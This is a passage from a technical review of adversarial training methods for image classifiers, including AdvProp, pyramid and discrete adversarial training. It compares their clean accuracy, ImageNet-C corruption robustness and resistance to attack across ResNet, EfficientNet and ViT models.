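| Standard | 86.6% | 70.9% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 70.1% | 58.3% | 47.8% | 37.0% | 27.9% |
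| Fast PAT | 71.5% | 61.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 36.6% | 29.1% |

Fast PAT is 15 points behind the standard model on clean images but almost 4 points ahead at the highest severity. The ℓ2 model shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Because the curves cross, these results support Liu and colleagues' claim more strongly than a flatter curve alone would, although Fast PAT's larger network may account for some of its lead.

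### Perturbing the network's features

RLAT stands for relaxed LPIPS adversarial training. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using features that a neural network computes from them. It tracks the difficulty of most corruptions better than the ℓ2 distance does. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ℓ2 distance between clean and JPEG-compressed images grows little with severity, while the LPIPS distance clearly increases.

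Ordinary adversarial training could use an LPIPS limit instead of an ℓ2 one, but keeping an image within that limit takes many passes through the network. Kireev and colleagues avoid this by perturbing the features directly. If $g_1, \dots, g_L$ are the successive parts of the network, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta^{(1)},\dots,\delta^{(L)}} \mathcal{L}\big(g_L(\cdots g_1(x+\delta^{(1)})\cdots+\delta^{(L)}),\,y\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta^{(l)}\|_2 \le \epsilon_l$$

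Each $\delta^{(l)}$ is a change to the input of one part of the network, with its own limit $\epsilon_l$. The problem is "relaxed" because the changed features need not correspond to any real image. A single gradient step solves it approximately. Training on ImageNet-100 took 6.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for ℓp adversarial training and 3.9 for standard training.

RLAT helps more when combined with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. AugMix alone reaches 52.3% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, and adding RLAT raises this to 54.8%. Adversarial examples can therefore improve accuracy beyond what ordinary augmentation achieves, but on this dataset AugMix alone helps several times as much as RLAT alone.

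### A small radius for ViT-B

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of architectures and training methods, includes a ViT-B adversarially trained on the full ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual radius. Each training batch had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Both this model and its counterpart with standard training used DeiT's recipe, which includes heavy augmentation.

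| Measure | Standard | Half adversarial, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-C score | 41.5 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet-O score | 20.9 | 19.5 |
| Resistance to small attacks | 18.7% | 75.8% |
| Resistance to medium attacks | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Resistance to large attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Resistance here is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under the worst of nine attacks. The ℓ∞ radii of the small, medium and large attacks are 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255.

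Tang and colleagues conclude that this training improves robustness to every type of noise they consider: adversarial, natural and "system" noise, which comes from differences in how software decodes and resizes images. The conclusion holds for these broad types but not for every test. The ImageNet-O score, which measures how well a model's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar objects, fell by 1.4 points. ImageNet-A accuracy hardly changed, and the model has almost no resistance to large attacks.

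The 7-point gain on ImageNet-C is more convincing because the two models share a training recipe, but both score low. Tang and colleagues label their scores 1 − mCE, but they report 41.4 for a standard ResNet-50, while ARES-Bench reports 23.3 for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy. Tang and colleagues' scores are therefore probably plain average accuracies. If so, the adversarially trained ViT-B is about 13 points below DeiT-B, whose average accuracy I estimate at 62%. A fully trained ViT might gain less.

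In another test, they trained ViT-B with basic augmentation and a perturbation radius of 16/255, again on half clean and half adversarial images. Clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and the ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 42.3. But DeiT's recipe without adversarial examples gives an ImageNet-C score of 41.5 and much better clean accuracy. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for ViTs.

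The same mixture lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks. Tang and colleagues took this to mean that adversarial training is especially suited to transformers and similar designs. But convolutional networks can also benefit if their normalization layers treat clean and adversarial images separately.

### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced AdvProp, which treats adversarial examples as extra training images. It minimizes the sum of a clean and an adversarial loss:

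$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;w) + \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y;w)\Big]$$

Earlier attempts to train on such a mixture had lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different activations, so statistics computed over both describe neither well. AdvProp therefore has two sets of batch-normalization layers, main and auxiliary, and shares all the other weights. A training step works as follows:

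1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

The finished model uses only the main layers, so it is no larger or slower than a standard one.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that increase in size from B0 to B7. For B7, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2% and mCE improved from 59.4 to 52.9. mCE improved for all eight sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

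Separating the statistics accounts for only part of this gain. When Xie and colleagues trained B7 on the same mixture with a single set of normalization layers, its mCE was 56.0. Adding adversarial examples lowered mCE by 3.4 points, and separating the statistics lowered it by another 3.1. For B6, the reductions were 4.8 and 2.2 points, respectively.

The best radius depends on network size. The smallest network, B0, has its highest clean accuracy at 1/255, while B7 does best at 4/255 or slightly above. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. This is another reason not to apply the best radius for a ResNet-18 to much larger networks.

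The standard EfficientNet-B7 is a weak baseline on corrupted images. The standard ConvNeXt-L has almost the same clean accuracy, 84.3%, but a lower mCE of 44.6. B7 may do worse partly because it normally takes images larger than ImageNet-C's 224 pixels. A network that already handles corruption well may gain less from AdvProp.

Results on the ResNet-50 vary between implementations. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version of the method that needs less compute, includes a reproduction of the original that gained 0.8 points on clean images and 6.5 on ImageNet-C. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues used the same split normalization in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022) and improved the mCE from 74.9 to 66.9. But the version in EasyRobust has an mCE of 77.6, no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the published result.

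AdvProp also seems to avoid much of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes in fog. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, its accuracy in fog is 88.2%, compared with 88.5% for the standard model and 77.5% for the best ℓ2 model. It does less well at low contrast, with 68.6% against 76.4% for the standard model and 63.5% for the ℓ2 model. Under Gaussian noise, it gains less than ℓ2 training does (77.0% against 83.4%). Separate normalization layers for clean images may help the network keep using low-frequency information.

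### Pyramid adversarial training

ViTs have no batch normalization, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. Herrmann and colleagues kept the two-part loss but changed the perturbation. Their starting point was that a strong change to individual pixels can destroy the object in an image, whereas a brightness change can be just as large and leave it recognizable. They therefore allow large changes to whole blocks and only small changes to single pixels:

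$$\hat{x} = C\Big(x + \sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\, C_\epsilon(\delta_s)\Big)$$

Here $\delta_s$ has one value for each square of $s\times s$ pixels in each colour channel. $C_\epsilon$ limits the values to $\epsilon = 6/255$, and the outer $C$ keeps the result within the valid colour range. The multipliers $m_s$ are 20, 10 and 1, so the attack can shift a $32\times 32$ square by up to 120/255, a $16\times 16$ square by up to 60/255 and a single pixel by up to 6/255. Much of the perturbation is far outside the usual ℓ∞ bound.

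They also match the randomness in the two halves of the loss. ViT training normally switches off random parts of the network (dropout) and skips random layers (stochastic depth). In matched training, the clean image and its adversarial version pass through the network with the same parts switched off. The results for ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
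| Standard, with RandAugment | 79.9% | 52.5 |
| Random pixel perturbations | 79.7% | 52.8 |
| Random pyramid perturbations | 80.1% | 52.5 |
| Adversarial pixel perturbations, 4/255 | 80.4% | 47.7 |
| Adversarial pyramid perturbations | 81.7% | 45.0 |
| Adversarial pyramid, dropout on clean images only | 79.4% | 54.7 |

Random perturbations of either kind have almost no effect, so the benefit comes from searching for harmful ones. Matching the dropout is also essential, because without it the pyramid model is worse than the standard one on both measures.

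Unlike the adversarially trained ViT-B in ARES-Bench, the pyramid model keeps its advantage when compared with a stronger peer. Its mCE is 3.5 points lower than DeiT-B's 48.5, at almost the same clean accuracy. With settings tuned for ImageNet-C, Herrmann and colleagues reached an mCE of 41.4.

The gain also holds with more pretraining data. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K with pyramid adversarial examples and then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet-1K images had an mCE of 40.9, compared with 46.7 for the same model without adversarial examples. Clean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.4%.

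The large block-wise changes are mostly low-frequency, and when Herrmann and colleagues added filtered noise to test images, the pyramid model withstood low-frequency noise better than the model trained on pixel perturbations. Pyramid training may therefore also reduce ℓp training's largest accuracy losses, which are on fog and contrast, but we can't tell from mCE because it averages over all corruption types.

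The main drawback is training time, since each attack step needs another pass through the network. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) shortens training by learning one perturbation for all images and updating it with gradients from the normal weight update. In one comparison, this cut training from 36.5 to 26.6 hours and increased the gain in clean accuracy from 0.6 to 2.0 points.

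### Discrete adversarial training

Another way to get large but plausible changes is to perturb a compressed description of the image. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, use VQGAN, an image generator that represents each small region by an entry from a fixed list of learned visual patterns. Let $Q(x)$ be the image that VQGAN reconstructs from these entries. Training proceeds as follows:

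1. Reconstruct the training image as $Q(x)$.
2. Pass the reconstruction through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
3. Multiply this gradient by 0.1 and add it to the original image, giving $x + \delta$.
4. Run VQGAN again and train the classifier on $Q(x+\delta)$.

The small change in step 3 can switch some regions to different entries in the list, which alters the image in ways that a pixel perturbation would not. No ℓp bound applies to the final image. Choosing an entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method copies the gradient from the reconstruction to the original, which also avoids computing gradients through VQGAN.

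For ViT-B, discrete adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.9% to 81.5% and improved mCE from 54.5 to 44.7, almost the same result as pyramid training. The ResNet-50 gained much less, and its mCE improved from 76.7 to 74.2.

Some of the ViT's gain may come from VQGAN rather than from the adversarial changes. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) gives a ViT the VQGAN entries alongside the pixels, without any adversarial training, and improves its mCE from 53.5 to 46.2. The two methods are not directly comparable, because this ViT also needs the entries at test time. Training on unperturbed reconstructions would be a better control.

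Mao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the mismatch that motivated AdvProp. They compared batch-normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images in a ResNet-50 and found that their discrete examples resemble clean images more closely than ordinary adversarial examples do. The network would then not need separate normalization layers to learn from clean images and discrete examples.

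Their best model on ImageNet-C is a ViT-H, a much larger transformer, pretrained as a masked autoencoder and then fine-tuned with discrete adversarial examples. It reaches 87.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 31.4. Ordinary fine-tuning already gives 86.9% and 33.9, so most of this performance comes from the model's size and pretraining.

### Learned adversarial noise

In Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training, a small generator network turns random numbers into noise of a fixed size. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier learns to lower it. Because the generator does not receive the image as input, it cannot fit a perturbation to each image and can only learn which kind of noise is most harmful in general. One version also lets the noise in neighbouring pixels be correlated.

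According to Mao and colleagues' EasyRobust tables, Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 has an mCE of 63.4, compared with 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy of 76.1%. This reduction in mCE is much larger than the one discrete adversarial training gives the same architecture, but three of the 15 test corruptions are noise.

Training with random Gaussian noise gives much of the same improvement in corruption accuracy as training with learned noise. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues measured 47.5% corruption accuracy for the standard model, 55.2% for a model trained with Gaussian noise on half its images, and 57.7% for Rusak and colleagues' learned-noise method. The learned-noise model kept more clean accuracy than the Gaussian one (85.9% against 83.8%), but part of that difference may come from starting with an already trained classifier.

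### Combining corruption accuracy with attack resistance

With these methods, adversarial examples can raise corruption accuracy on the full ImageNet without lowering clean accuracy. There is much less evidence about the models' resistance to strong attacks. Xie and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for AdvProp, and Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern.

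In Mao and colleagues' main results, discrete adversarial training raises ViT-B's accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, from 44.3% to 51.8%. FGSM is a weak test, since the standard ResNet-50 keeps 12.2% accuracy under it but none under AutoAttack at 4/255.

EasyRobust's most attack-resistant model is a Swin-B with 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while its best model on corruptions is the ViT-H with an mCE of 31.4. The two models differ in architecture, size, pretraining and the kind of adversarial training.

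Mao and colleagues also report two versions of ViT-B, each with only one of the two scores:

| ViT-B in EasyRobust | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 70.6% | 43.0% | – |
| Discrete adversarial training | 81.4% | – | 45.6 |

Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-B, which has 49.7% robust accuracy, gives an idea of the first missing mCE. Its mCE is 63.4, about 18 points worse than the discrete version's.

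No model described here both matches a comparable, well-trained standard model on ImageNet-C and has high robust accuracy at 4/255. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B comes closest, but it beats only a poorly trained peer and is 15 points behind DeiT-B. Tang and colleagues' ViT-B trained at 16/255 also improves on its peer under corruption and attack. However, only 22.3% of its correct answers stay correct under their medium attacks, and a standard model trained with a better recipe nearly matches its corruption score.

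A model between these extremes may be possible, for example one trained with pyramid perturbations and a larger share of adversarial images. A simpler first step would be to evaluate the discrete ViT-B with AutoAttack at 4/255 and the ℓ∞-robust one on ImageNet-C.
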